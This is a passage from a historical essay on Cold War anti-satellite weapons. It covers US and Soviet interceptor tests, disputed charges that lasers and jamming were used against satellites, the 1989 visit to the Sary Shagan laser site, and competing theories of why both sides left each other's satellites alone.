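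1. A rocket from Cape Canaveral put two craft into a circular orbit 220 km high. The target was the rocket's own second stage, fitted with radar and with infrared, visible-light and ultraviolet sensors. The interceptor carried the warhead and homing sensor of a Phoenix air-to-air missile.
2. The interceptor moved 200 km away. Ninety minutes after launch, the second stage observed another rocket taking off from New Mexico.
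3. At 205 minutes both craft fired their engines and flew towards each other. They collided at nearly 3 km per second.

The collision produced 16 tracked pieces of debris, all of which fell into the atmosphere within two months. The aim was to learn how to intercept an accelerating target, such as a missile whose engine is still burning. SDI treated the experiment as missile-defence research, so it could go ahead while Congress prohibited tests of anti-satellite weapons. Yet the experiment had put an interceptor into orbit and destroyed an object there, much as a co-orbital weapon would. It also fit the description in Andropov's condition more closely than the F-15 missile did, but the Soviet Union still did not resume testing.

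Soviet designers were working on several weapons of their own. Skif, begun in 1976, was to be a satellite that attacked other satellites with a laser. By 1984 it still had no laser suitable for space, so the government ordered a demonstration craft with a laser already developed for an aircraft. In July 1985, one month before Reagan approved the Solwind test, the Soviet leadership ordered an even simpler version, Skif-DM, for launch in 1986.

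Skif-DM began as a mock-up, but engineers added a radar, a low-power laser for aiming and a set of targets to release in orbit. It was also meant to test an exhaust system for a future laser weapon. In February 1987 Soviet officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests because they might have undermined the Soviet position in arms-control talks. Skif-DM took off on 15 May 1987, four days before the House voted to continue the American ban. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on the next craft stopped by September.

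Naryad-V was a more practical project. It would have used converted SS-19 nuclear missiles to launch interceptors from silos at targets anywhere from low to geostationary orbit. The Soviets estimated that an attack would take between 30 minutes and seven hours, and officials at one point discussed deploying as many as 100. In 1985 designers hoped to begin flight tests in 1987. The only known test, on 20 November 1990, was suborbital.

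Podvig reports that the moratorium complicated work on IS-MU, an improved version of the existing interceptor, and that the Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end the project in order to strengthen the Soviet negotiating position. The defence industry argued that the country might need the weapon against American missile-defence satellites, and the military accepted it for service in April 1991. Kontakt also remained in development until at least 1989, although Congress had stopped the American tests that prompted it. There is no evidence that Kontakt ever flew.

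### Did the ban end the American weapon?

The congressional ban prevented tests that would probably have taken place, including the three attacks on targets in space that the Pentagon wanted to carry out in 1988.

But the missile's cost was already rising before the test ban began in December 1985, and reviewers had found many technical risks. In March 1986 the White House (1986) acknowledged cost and technical problems, and blamed many of them on the ban and other changes by Congress. The ban was then three months old, so it could not have caused the earlier problems, though it did make them harder to fix. By then Brown and Les Aspin, another Democratic representative, opposed continuing the programme at all.

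In April 1988, the House rejected an indefinite extension of the test ban by eight votes. The administration had already given up its planned tests. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* attributes the administration's decision to discouragement over earlier congressional action, and notes that the new budget request contained no money for a test. The administration did not revive the missile after the vote. The ban had probably denied the Air Force its best chance to save the troubled missile, but the missile's cost and limited reach would have remained obstacles even if Congress had allowed more tests.

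## Suspected lasers and jamming against satellites, 1975–1989

A laser or a jammer can disable a satellite for a few minutes and leave no wreckage. Between 1975 and 1989, Americans repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of using these weapons against satellites or preparing to. If the Soviet Union did use them, it was less restrained than the lack of destroyed satellites suggests.

The table lists each of the main charges as confirmed if good evidence supports it, disputed if credible evidence conflicts, and unsupported if nobody has published evidence that others can check.

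| Charge against the Soviet Union | Grade |
|---|---|
| A laser blinded an American early-warning satellite in 1975 | Unsupported |
| Lasers at the Sary Shagan test range could destroy satellites | Disputed, and probably false |
| A laser there struck the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1984 | Unsupported |
| Soviet transmitters jammed American satellites in 1983–84 | Unsupported |
| Soviet engineers encrypted radio data from missile tests | Confirmed, but this did not interfere with satellites |

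The Soviet government does not seem to have made similar charges in the 1970s. In a report of July 1979, printed in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, the State Department described six Soviet complaints about American compliance with arms agreements. None of the six was about interference with a Soviet satellite.

### The infrared flashes of 1975

On 18 October 1975 an American early-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean detected a flash 1,000 times as bright as the launch of a long-range missile. Its infrared sensors then blacked out, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*, a 1984 article based on trade journals and official sources. Several such events occurred in different parts of the Soviet Union that October and November.

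A strong infrared beam could overload a satellite's heat sensors, and some American experts suspected a Soviet laser. Aviation Week (1975) reported the suspicion on 8 December. In the same issue, Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, accused Secretary of State Henry Kissinger of concealing Soviet violations of the SALT agreements.

By 12 January 1976 the Defense Department instead attributed the events to large fires caused by natural gas pipelines that had broken in several places. It gave this explanation in a paper that Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, passed to Brent Scowcroft with President Ford's comments. The department wrote that the events were local and had not reduced the satellite system's ability to warn of missile launches.

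Pipeline breaks explain flashes in several parts of the country more easily than powerful lasers at separate sites would. The best-known Soviet laser site was also unfinished in 1975. Its scientists later told American visitors that they had completed the main building in the late 1970s and the building for a second laser in 1982.

Some doubts remained. The Defense Department wrote only that analysis had "essentially eliminated" its concerns, and intelligence agencies kept watching for more flashes. The reported blackout is hard to reconcile with an unaffected warning system. Both could be true if the glare briefly overloaded part of one satellite's view, but the department gave no measurements that would settle the question.

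The Ford administration also had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. The paper was meant to accompany a reply to Senator William Proxmire, who had written about Soviet compliance, and Ford noted that it "may answer responsible critics". Reagan's officials had the opposite incentive, since they were publicly accusing Moscow of breaking agreements. Yet in 1984 officials told the Christian Science Monitor that they did not suspect Soviet lasers in any of the later blackouts either, including one in late 1982, and blamed reflected sunlight instead.

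### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Suspicion later centred on Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. Soviet engineers built a laser centre there in the 1970s under the Terra-3 programme. According to Astronautix's *Terra-3*, the lasers were too weak to stop missiles, so they would at first have been used mainly to blind satellites' optical sensors.

American officials described far more powerful lasers. General John Piotrowski, head of US Space Command, told reporters that two lasers at the site could destroy satellites in low orbit and damage satellites at altitudes up to about 1,200 km. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1987) reports that he also thought the lasers could harm sensors as high as geostationary orbit, if those sensors were sensitive to the lasers' wavelength.

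Soviet officials replied that the site only tracked satellites. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, scientific director of the work, wanted to prove it. In *Reference note* (7 February 1987), he proposed that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists on a four-hour trip to the site. He complained that the American claims were winning support for SDI, including from Britain's foreign secretary.

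Other officials opposed the idea in an internal paper, *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They agreed that the lasers were weak. One device, LE-1, measured the positions of objects up to 500 km away, using a battery of ruby lasers that looked "like a museum item". The other, Terra-3K, used a laser of about 5 kilowatts. But they wrote that any specialist would recognise Terra-3K as equipment for developing a laser weapon's aiming system. They therefore argued that a visit would make the Soviet Union look either backward or dishonest. They also asked why Moscow should prove that it had no laser able to counter SDI.

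The visit took place in July 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that favoured arms control, organised it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Physics Today (1989) reports that the group included three members of Congress and that the stop at Sary Shagan was unscheduled. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, recorded what they found:

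- Nineteen ruby lasers had an average power of 5 watts each.
- A carbon dioxide laser produced 20 kilowatts, but only 1–2 kilowatts reached the mirrors that aimed the beam.
- The mirrors had no cooling, and the computers used 1960s technology and punch cards.
- Nearby was an empty underground hall about 70 metres long. Soviet engineers had built it around 1970 for a high-power laser, possibly driven by chemical explosions, but had abandoned the project.

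The carbon dioxide beam was less than 30 cm wide when it left the building. At its wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, a beam that narrow would spread to at least 34 metres across at a satellite 400 km up. Two kilowatts over that area is about 2 watts per square metre, roughly 1/600 of the intensity of sunlight and too weak to burn a satellite. A telescope pointed at the beam would have been more vulnerable, because it concentrates light on a sensitive detector.

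The visitors estimated that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. Pentagon analysts watched the visitors' videotape but did not change their view, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that a brief visit had shown only part of a much larger military programme.

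Gaffney was right that the Soviet programme was larger. The opponents of Velikhov's plan mentioned Gamma, a newer project for attacking targets in space, with an experimental module due at Sary Shagan by 1991. But this does not support the Pentagon's claim about the existing lasers. The plan's opponents were officials advising their own leaders in private, and they had little reason to understate the lasers' power.

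The Soviet hosts were not fully candid either. They told the visitors that the site was used for research on laser radar, which measures a target's position with reflected light. This was accurate for LE-1, but the carbon dioxide laser probably belonged to Terra-3K, and if so, the hosts left out its connection with weapons.

### The Challenger story

Astronautix also reports that Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wanted to challenge the Americans over SDI. In this account, Terra-3 tracked the shuttle Challenger with a low-power laser on 10 October 1984 as a "warning shot", and equipment on board malfunctioned. In some versions the crew also suffered discomfort or temporary blindness.

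LE-1 could in principle have shone a laser on the shuttle, because it was designed for objects at that distance. Its ruby lasers fired pulses lasting 30 billionths of a second, which might have dazzled someone looking straight at the beam. But the site's scientists told Cochran and colleagues that they had never managed to track a satellite continuously. They had tried with a Soviet satellite that carried a reflector to send the light straight back. American engineers also relied on a special mirror in June 1985, when a laser in Hawaii followed a shuttle for about two and a half minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Offers Dazzling Light Show With Music in Successful Test*.

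People with good reason to mention an attack on Challenger did not. Piotrowski in 1987 and the Pentagon in 1989 tried to convince the public that the lasers were dangerous, but neither cited the shuttle in their reported remarks. The Soviet officials who opposed Velikhov's invitation did not mention it either, though a recent attack on an American crew from the same site would have been a strong argument for keeping Americans away.

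### Jamming and encryption

In June 1984 the *Washington Times* and *Defense Daily* reported that the Soviet Union was jamming American satellites that monitored its missile tests. The Heritage Foundation wrote that defence and intelligence officials had confirmed the reports. The interference had supposedly begun after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Intelligence experts called it deliberate because it was electronically precise and coincided with test flights.

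The timing does not prove intent, because radars and transmitters at a test range are busy during a flight and could cause interference by accident. Signals matched to a satellite's own frequencies would be better evidence, but the anonymous officials released no measurements. The list of seven Soviet violations that Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984 did not include jamming. The Heritage Foundation published the jamming charge 16 days after the House voted to restrict American anti-satellite tests, and used it to argue for those tests.

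The charge could still be true. Jamming required only ordinary radio technology, and the Soviet Union had a motive to hide its missile tests. Secret American files seem more likely to confirm this suspected attack than any of the others.

The Heritage Foundation treated the encryption of telemetry, the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, as another form of interference with satellites. Encryption makes the data unreadable but, unlike jamming, leaves the satellite working normally. The 1972 agreements had separate bans on interference and concealment, and they banned concealment only where it impeded verification.

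Soviet engineers almost certainly encrypted telemetry, but it is less clear that this broke an agreement. In 1979 the State Department judged that encryption had not impeded verification of the 1972 agreements. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty itself.

According to the Heritage Foundation, Soviet engineers later encrypted more than 90 per cent of the test data from the SS-X-25 missile. This made it harder to tell whether the SS-X-25 was a second new type of missile, which SALT II did not allow. The Federation of American Scientists responded to Reagan's charges by saying that it was "a tricky business" to accuse others of violating treaties one had refused to ratify.

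The two governments settled some disputes about concealment because both could see the disputed object. In 1977 American satellites observed a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range, and Soviet crews removed it after the United States objected. American crews had been covering silos with shelters of about 250 square metres during construction. After the Soviet Union complained, the United States reduced their size by almost 50 per cent in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

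### Why interference was hard to deter or prohibit

A flash of light or a burst of radio noise ends before anyone can inspect it. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished a "hard kill", which leaves visible proof, from a "functional kill", which disables a target in a way nobody can immediately detect. After a functional kill, the satellite's owner has to rule out breakdowns, accidents and natural causes before blaming anyone.

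A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the victim can identify the attacker in time. The Defense Department issued its paper clearing the Soviet Union 86 days after the flash of October 1975. In a nuclear crisis, a president might have had only minutes to decide. Responding quickly could have meant punishing the Soviet Union for a gas fire. If the president waited, the satellite might have recovered before the United States responded, and destroying a Soviet satellite then would have looked like the first serious attack.

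Better sensors could have helped, but the technology was slow to arrive. Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites* describes American experiments with such sensors after the Cold War.

Military researchers had long seen advantages in disabling satellites without destroying them. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* recounts that NASA told Congress in 1958 about research into ways to "nullify the information" from an enemy satellite without necessarily shooting it down. In September 1971, American officials requested a plan to shine a laser at one of their own CORONA reconnaissance satellites. The cable, *Laser Illuminated Satellite Vehicle Photographic Experiment* (1971), proposed starting at a level the satellite could detect. Stronger and possibly destructive levels could follow once the second film capsule was back on Earth.

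Any ban on lasers would have had to distinguish weapons from measuring instruments. LE-1 shone light on satellites to find their positions, and a weapon would do much the same with more power. Banning all such illumination would have stopped this kind of tracking, while banning only harmful illumination would have required the satellite's owner to prove harm, which might have revealed how sensitive the satellite was.

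The Defense Department barred itself from shining a laser on any spacecraft without the owner's permission, according to *Space Policy for Laser Imaging of Foreign Spacecraft* (Idell, 1992). Another possibility was to limit a laser's brightness, meaning how much power it could concentrate in a given direction. The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop with Soviet scientists in 1989 on how to verify such a limit. It could have allowed weak tracking lasers while banning powerful weapons, but it would not have affected jamming.

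### Suspicion in private and in public

American officials never raised the 1975 flashes with Moscow, because their analysis had found no questionable Soviet activity. They presumably also saw no risk of nuclear war, so the 1971 duty to report interference did not apply.

The U.S. government usually investigated privately before accusing anyone. A small group of officials reviewed the intelligence, and the president decided whether to raise the matter, either through diplomats or in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private and handled compliance with the 1972 agreements. Robert Buchheim, who had led the American side in the 1979 anti-satellite talks, told the U.S. Senate that Soviet officials tolerated even the word "cheating" in the commission, but "do not take well to it out in the street".

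Private complaints could work quickly. In February 1975 the United States asked about an air-defence radar that appeared to be tracking missiles during Soviet tests. Such tracking might have violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American sensors detected no more of it after that month.

In the paper that Connor forwarded, the Defense Department conceded that withholding the facts might have encouraged rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating". In February 1978 the government sent the Senate a public summary of the compliance disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* says the summary was meant to calm critics' fears. In March the Soviet government objected to the summary's publication.

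Soviet officials were divided over secrecy too. According to Velikhov, the Foreign Ministry supported his proposal for a visit, while the commander of the air-defence forces feared that it would help the Americans guess future Soviet plans. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was half in favour and half against. He warned that the Pentagon might point to the size of the buildings as evidence that the Soviet Union intended to build laser weapons later.

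The 1989 visit did not change the Pentagon's public position, but exchanges continued that December, when ten Soviet scientists and negotiators toured an SDI laser site in California run by the company TRW. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) reports that the United States hoped the tour would advance its proposal for regular laboratory visits under a treaty.

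## Why both sides spared each other's satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons more than 1,700 times during the Cold War, but Krepon and Clary count only 53 tests of anti-satellite weapons. The United States had about 1,000 launchers for intercontinental missiles but deployed two Thor interceptors against satellites.

Scholars have asked different questions about this gap. John Lewis Gaddis asked why each government tolerated the other's spy satellites. Stares (1985) asked why there was no arms race in space for more than 25 years, and why that began to change in the late 1970s. An answer to one may not answer the other, because a government can have good reasons to leave satellites alone in peacetime and still want a weapon to destroy them in a war.

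### Satellites that steadied deterrence

If satellites eased fears of a surprise attack, as Gaddis thought, each side gained from having a well-informed opponent.

A 1977 paper released by the NRO states that the United States had accepted arms limits on the assumption that satellites and related equipment could provide conclusive evidence of Soviet violations. It adds that verification required Soviet leaders to believe that the satellites could find what the Americans were looking for. If Moscow had been able to blind the satellites at will, they would have been much less useful for gathering evidence or convincing Soviet leaders that they worked.

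Researchers writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argue that satellite reconnaissance makes surprise attacks harder and appears to have contributed to peace. This benefit explains restraint only if leaders recognised it at the time, and there is little evidence that Soviet leaders did before the arms talks of 1969–72. In the early 1960s, American photographs exposed military weaknesses that the Soviet Union had reason to hide. Moscow had more to gain from a well-informed opponent later, once the Soviet missile force had caught up with the American one.

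If Gaddis is right, each side should have spared the satellites that watched missile sites but not those that guided missiles to ships. The 1972 agreements roughly followed this pattern, and so did President Ford's advisers when they chose ocean-surveillance satellites as their main targets. The Soviet interceptor fits the pattern less well, because its original targets were probably American spy satellites.

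Bateman (2020), in *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*, writes that in the 1970s both countries began using intelligence satellites to support forces in the field. The same satellites that reassured each side in peacetime thus became more valuable targets in a war. This plausibly also answers Stares's question about why competition grew in the late 1970s.

### The danger of starting a nuclear war

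Krepon and Clary put more weight on the fear that an attack on satellites would look like the beginning of a nuclear war. Both countries had forces ready to launch quickly. An interceptor launched from the ground also left no doubt about who had sent it, and the victim might have retaliated within minutes.

Bateman cites a 1972 memorandum by Amrom Katz, an American who had worked on early reconnaissance satellites. Katz argued that the Soviet Union would not use anti-satellite weapons because the consequences would be too grave, though he was guessing at Soviet thinking from the outside. In 1978 the head of the CIA, Stansfield Turner, said that the "Russians can kill us in space". This does not contradict Katz's argument, because Turner was describing what the Soviet Union could do, not what it would choose to do.

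This explanation works best for early-warning satellites and is weaker for a single camera satellite in peacetime. The Soviet shootdown of a U-2 in 1960 ruined a summit, and destroying one unmanned satellite might also have caused no more than a diplomatic crisis.

Fear of nuclear war also does not explain why anti-satellite tests were so rare, since a country that shoots at its own target does not threaten anyone's warning system. *Space and nuclear deterrence*, a later essay by Krepon in The Space Review, concedes this, noting that both countries tested nuclear weapons far more than they needed to, even though those weapons were much more dangerous.

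### Reach and retaliation

No interceptor in service could reach the highest satellites, which is the simplest explanation for their safety. Camera satellites, however, always flew low enough for both countries' weapons to reach.

Sources disagree about whether the American F-15 missile could have attacked Soviet satellites that swung between low and high altitudes. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* suggests that it could have if the aircraft had refuelled in flight, or if the Navy had launched the missile from F-14s on carriers. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that it could not reach the Soviet warning satellites from its planned bases. Both could be right, because these satellites came low only over the southern hemisphere, far from those bases. The question never became practical because the missile did not enter service.

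Fear of retaliation could have protected satellites at any altitude. In *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, Koplow distinguishes retaliation in kind, such as destroying a satellite in return, from other retaliation, such as attacking a base. He argues that a threat to retaliate in kind is weak when the country making it depends on satellites more than its opponent does. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War and concludes that an American anti-satellite weapon was unlikely to deter a Soviet attack.

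The Cold War offers a rough test of this argument because the two countries mostly had working interceptors at different times. Only the United States had one in service from 1963 until the early 1970s, and only the Soviet Union did from 1975 until the end of the Cold War. If fear of enemy interceptors had been the main restraint, each country should have been bolder when it alone had the weapon. There is no confirmed case of either attacking the other's satellites during those periods.

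The test is imperfect because the country without an interceptor could still have used nuclear missiles against low satellites or retaliated on Earth. But if each side feared that, the explanation is much the same as Krepon and Clary's argument about nuclear war.

### Damage to orbits that both countries used

In *The Politics of Space Security*, Moltz argues that historians should treat space as a problem of environmental security rather than military strategy. In his account, both programmes began as hostile and largely unrestricted military projects, but leaders gradually learned that some weapons would ruin an environment they needed. They accepted limits in return for safe access to orbit for reconnaissance, early warning, weather forecasting and civilian work.

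Moltz estimates that a dozen nuclear explosions or a large amount of fast-moving debris could have made low orbit useless indefinitely. He does not think awareness of this danger made restraint inevitable, because bad communication or an attempt by one side to gain an advantage could have led to confrontation.

In *The Past, Present, and Future of Space Security*, Moltz (2007) applies the theory to the Cold War period by period. Restraint required leaders both to recognise a shared danger and to be politically willing to cooperate.

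1. From 1957 to 1962 neither condition held. The two countries carried out nine nuclear tests in space, and two more American attempts failed. Even after the American Starfish Prime explosion damaged satellites, the tests continued.
2. From the autumn of 1962 both conditions began to appear. Leaders had seen the damage, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them how close they were to war. They banned nuclear tests in space in 1963 and signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.
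3. From 1970 to 1975 good relations allowed them to go further, and the Soviet Union stopped testing its interceptor.
4. From 1976 to 1987 relations worsened and both countries tested anti-satellite weapons, but the main agreements survived.

The theory is persuasive about nuclear explosions. The test ban came just over a year after Starfish Prime, and Soviet designers rejected a nuclear warhead for their interceptor. But the United States put its Thor missiles on alert in 1964, knowing that their warheads could damage its own satellites.

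Moltz's argument is less convincing about debris. The Soviet interceptor tests scattered hundreds of large fragments, and the United States shattered the Solwind satellite in 1985. Krepon writes in his essay that few people appreciated the danger during the Cold War because so few tests created debris. A fragment of Solwind came within a mile of the new International Space Station, but only 14 years after the test. Krepon seems to have changed his emphasis, since he and Clary listed debris among the reasons for Cold War caution in their 2003 book.

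Learning also cannot explain reversals. Soviet officials knew no less about the hazards of space in 1976 than in 1972, but they resumed testing. Moltz attributes the change to worsening relations, so political willingness, his second condition, explains most of what happened in that period, and the environment explains little.

### Restraint on condition

Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control* (2014, first published in 1991) looks at how the two countries responded to each other's moves. The book builds on the work of Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist who studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In the tit-for-tat strategy, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

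In Axelrod's scoring, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. A player who exploits a cooperative opponent gets 5, and the opponent gets nothing. A player who exploits a tit-for-tat opponent once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, by scoring 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points in the next round, if there is one, by scoring 0 instead of 3. Cheating therefore lowers the player's expected score only if the chance of a next round is greater than two in three. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades easily meet that condition.

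Weber argues that many strategies resemble tit for tat, but that only one type, which he calls "enhanced contingent restraint", promoted cooperation in American and Soviet arms control. Contingent restraint means holding back only if the rival does too. His book examines missile defences, missiles with several warheads, and anti-satellite weapons.

President Carter's most direct attempt at conditional restraint was a private understanding in 1978 that linked American anti-satellite tests to Soviet behaviour. Moscow did not know about it, so it could not influence Soviet decisions. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post describes a more deliberate process, in which officials worked out unwritten rules and sent signals such as visibly cancelling a planned anti-satellite demonstration. Some signals of that kind may have worked.

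The test suspensions of 1985–88 fit Weber's idea much better. Each country publicly tied its pause to the other's behaviour, but the Soviet Union did not follow strict tit for tat, since it kept its moratorium after the Solwind test.

Ford ordered an American anti-satellite weapon in 1977, within a year of the Soviet Union resuming its tests in 1976. His advisers wanted the weapon mainly to protect ships, so the order was less a response to the Soviet tests than the timing suggests.

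### Cost, politics and other weapons

Both countries may also have built few interceptors because the available ones were not very good. Krepon and Clary describe Cold War anti-satellite weapons as either too crude or too futuristic. Lasers in orbit might have allowed faster attacks with less debris, but they were expensive to launch, hard to maintain and difficult to defend. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty hindered testing of the more advanced ideas, and Congress resisted the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret it.

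The United States and the Soviet Union could have afforded more than a handful of interceptors, so a lack of money probably does not explain their restraint. Krepon and Clary say that money did not seriously limit the nuclear competition, in which the two countries produced about 125,000 warheads. The small number of interceptors suggests that both governments thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

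Gouveia, writing after the Cold War, argues that the United States researched space weapons without deploying them, and so avoided both difficult funding decisions and a possible arms race. That description fits the years after 1975 well, but not the 1960s, when the United States had nuclear-armed interceptors on alert.

In a later essay, Krepon adds that both countries had less need for dedicated anti-satellite weapons because they had other ways to threaten satellites. Ballistic missiles, missile-defence interceptors, lasers and jammers could all do so, though the two countries had built many of them for other purposes. If he is right, the small number of dedicated weapons makes both countries look more restrained than they were.

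Domestic politics clearly mattered in Washington, where Congress stopped tests that the administration wanted. In Moscow, the Foreign Ministry and the defence industry argued over the interceptor at the end of the 1980s, but much less is known about earlier disputes. Neither cost nor politics explains why neither side attacked the other's satellites with weapons already in service.

### The explanations against the cases

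In the table, "yes" means an explanation predicts what happened, "no" means it predicts the opposite, and a dash means it predicts little either way.

| Explanation | Spy satellites left alone, 1960–72 | American nuclear interceptors on alert, 1963–70 | Soviet tests resume, 1976 | Both suspend tests, 1985–88 | Warning satellites left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites steadied deterrence | Partly | — | No | — | Yes |
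| An attack risked nuclear war | Partly | No | — | — | Yes |
| Weapons could not reach the target | Only before the Soviet interceptor worked | — | — | — | Yes |
| Fear of retaliation | Partly | Yes | — | — | Partly |
| Damage to shared orbits | — | No | No | Partly | — |
| Conditional restraint (Weber) | Partly | — | No | Yes | — |
| Cost and domestic politics | — | Partly | — | Yes, in Washington | — |

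Some of these grades are debatable. Fear of retaliation gets a "yes" for the American interceptors because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to be able to respond in kind. Damage to shared orbits gets only a "partly" for the suspensions of the 1980s because the arguments at the time were mostly about verification, missile defence and the military balance, although worry about debris would have been a good reason to stop testing.

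Low military value is the most convincing reason for restraint in building anti-satellite weapons. The American nuclear interceptors were useful mainly against orbital bombs, which never appeared, and other weapons could perform some of the same tasks. When the Ford administration found targets that it badly wanted to destroy, it ordered a new weapon within months. The Soviet Union kept improving its interceptor even while it was not testing it. This looks more like a series of judgements about usefulness than a shared decision not to arm.

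Politics had more influence on testing. Moltz treats the pause of the early 1970s as restraint by both countries, but it required little sacrifice from the United States, which had already decided to shut down its Thor interceptors and had no replacement ready to test. The Soviet Union had just completed its trials. The suspension of 1985–88 is better evidence of restraint, since the US Air Force had a new missile and wanted to test it. However, Congress imposed that restraint over the administration's objections.

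The restraint in using these weapons is harder to attribute to one cause. Neither country had much to gain from destroying a satellite in peacetime. The attacker would have exposed its own satellites to retaliation and might have set off a crisis, and the owner could often have replaced the lost satellite. Soviet satellites wore out quickly, so the Soviet Union was used to launching new ones. Krepon and Clary count 3,718 Soviet payloads placed in orbit between 1957 and 2000, against 980 American ones.

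### Why warning satellites were a different case

The safety of camera satellites is better evidence of restraint than the safety of early-warning satellites. By the early 1970s the Soviet interceptor could reach American camera satellites, and Soviet leaders had strong reasons to dislike what those satellites photographed, but they left them alone. The Soviet Union had similar satellites of its own and had promised in 1972 not to interfere with American ones used for verification. Gaddis's and Weber's arguments both apply to this case.

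Early-warning satellites in geostationary orbit did not depend on this restraint, because no interceptor in service could reach them. The danger of nuclear war would have been an excellent reason to spare them, perhaps a better one than any that protected camera satellites. But because neither side had an interceptor that could reach them, the absence of such attacks does not show whether either side would have chosen to spare them.

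The weapons each country planned are better evidence. In 1976 Ford's advisers considered seeking limits on high-altitude interceptors before either country had one, and Ford ordered an interceptor for low orbits only. This suggests that American officials saw some value in keeping interceptors out of high orbits. However, the same order included electronic equipment to disable satellites as high as geostationary orbit.

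Soviet designers went further in the 1980s with Naryad-V, a planned interceptor meant to reach geostationary orbit. The project shows that the Soviet government was willing to develop a weapon that could reach American warning satellites, but not that the designers intended to attack them, since communications satellites also flew in that orbit. If Naryad-V had entered service, the warning satellites' safety would have depended on Soviet caution for the first time.

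### A restraint that no war tested

The most serious objection to all these theories is that the restraint may have been quite ordinary. The two countries never fought each other directly, and countries at peace do not usually destroy each other's property. As long as the peace lasted, a government that had resolved never to attack a satellite would have had the same record as one that planned to attack dozens on the first day of a war.

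Soviet doctrine supports the objection. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* quotes a 1965 Soviet definition that gave the main purpose of "anti-space defense" as destroying orbiting space systems that an enemy used for military purposes. The Soviet exercise of 1982 and Ford's order for an American interceptor also support the objection.

Despite this objection, the peacetime record still has some value as evidence. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in peacetime, so peace did not protect every means of reconnaissance. The Soviet government could also have kept calling spy satellites unlawful, but it dropped that claim.

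A few crises also came close enough to war to be informative. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert. The Soviet interceptor had been in service for eight months by then, but no Soviet attack on an American satellite during the crisis is known. This is modest evidence, because the alert was short and Soviet leaders may not have intended to fight.

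The theories also disagree about what would have happened in a war, which is where the evidence runs out.

- In Axelrod's game, cooperation depends on the expectation of another round. A government that thought it was about to lose a war, or to be destroyed, would have had much less reason to protect a future arrangement. Conditional restraint should therefore have weakened quickly.
- Fear of nuclear war should have protected warning satellites during a conventional war, when leaders would still have hoped to avoid a nuclear one. Once nuclear missiles had been launched, that fear would no longer have restrained anyone.
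- Moltz's concern for shared orbits might have discouraged nuclear explosions in space and very large attacks. It would have done little to stop an attack on one or two low satellites.
- Gaddis's argument gives the least protection to satellites that helped commanders find targets, so ocean-surveillance satellites would have been in danger from the first day.

Krepon's essay quotes two American scholars, Kurt Gottfried and Richard Ned Lebow, who judged that anti-satellite weapons were much more likely to turn a crisis into a war, or to widen a war, than to help with military missions or deterrence. That was a good reason for leaders to hold back, but a commander whose ships were under attack could have found the immediate case for destroying a Soviet radar satellite more compelling.

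### What Soviet archives could settle

Declassified American papers have already changed historians' account of why Ford ordered an anti-satellite weapon. Soviet records could change the explanations for the two sides' restraint at least as much, because many of those explanations rest on American guesses about Soviet motives.

Some Soviet material is available. Moltz draws on declassified Soviet documents as well as interviews, and Bateman (2024), in *Weapons in Space*, uses Soviet, European and American papers. The papers that Podvig studied are most helpful on the weapons and moratorium of the 1980s. Several other kinds of record would bear directly on the disputed points:

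- War plans for the interceptor would show which satellites Soviet officers meant to attack and at what stage. Plans to attack camera satellites early in a conventional war would confine Gaddis's regime to peacetime.
- Target lists for Naryad-V would be the best evidence about warning satellites. If planners had left them off the list even though the weapon could reach them, they were sparing them on purpose.
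- Leadership papers from 1963 might explain why Moscow stopped seeking a ban on spy satellites. They could mention the new Soviet satellites, the lack of a weapon, or the value of letting the Americans see.
- The orders that halted tests in the early 1970s, in 1978 and in 1983 would show whether Soviet leaders were making a conditional offer to the United States, as Weber's theory suggests, or had simply finished a set of trials.
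- Design papers from the early 1960s could test Moltz's theory. Worry about radiation damage to Soviet satellites would support him, whereas a preference for conventional explosives on other grounds would not.

The rules for launching the interceptor might be better evidence of how much Moscow feared escalation than the plans for using it. If only the leaders who controlled nuclear weapons could approve an attack, they probably regarded it as a step towards nuclear war. If an air-defence commander could approve one during a conventional conflict, fear of escalation restrained Moscow much less than Katz had supposed.

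## Whether the restraint outlasted the Cold War

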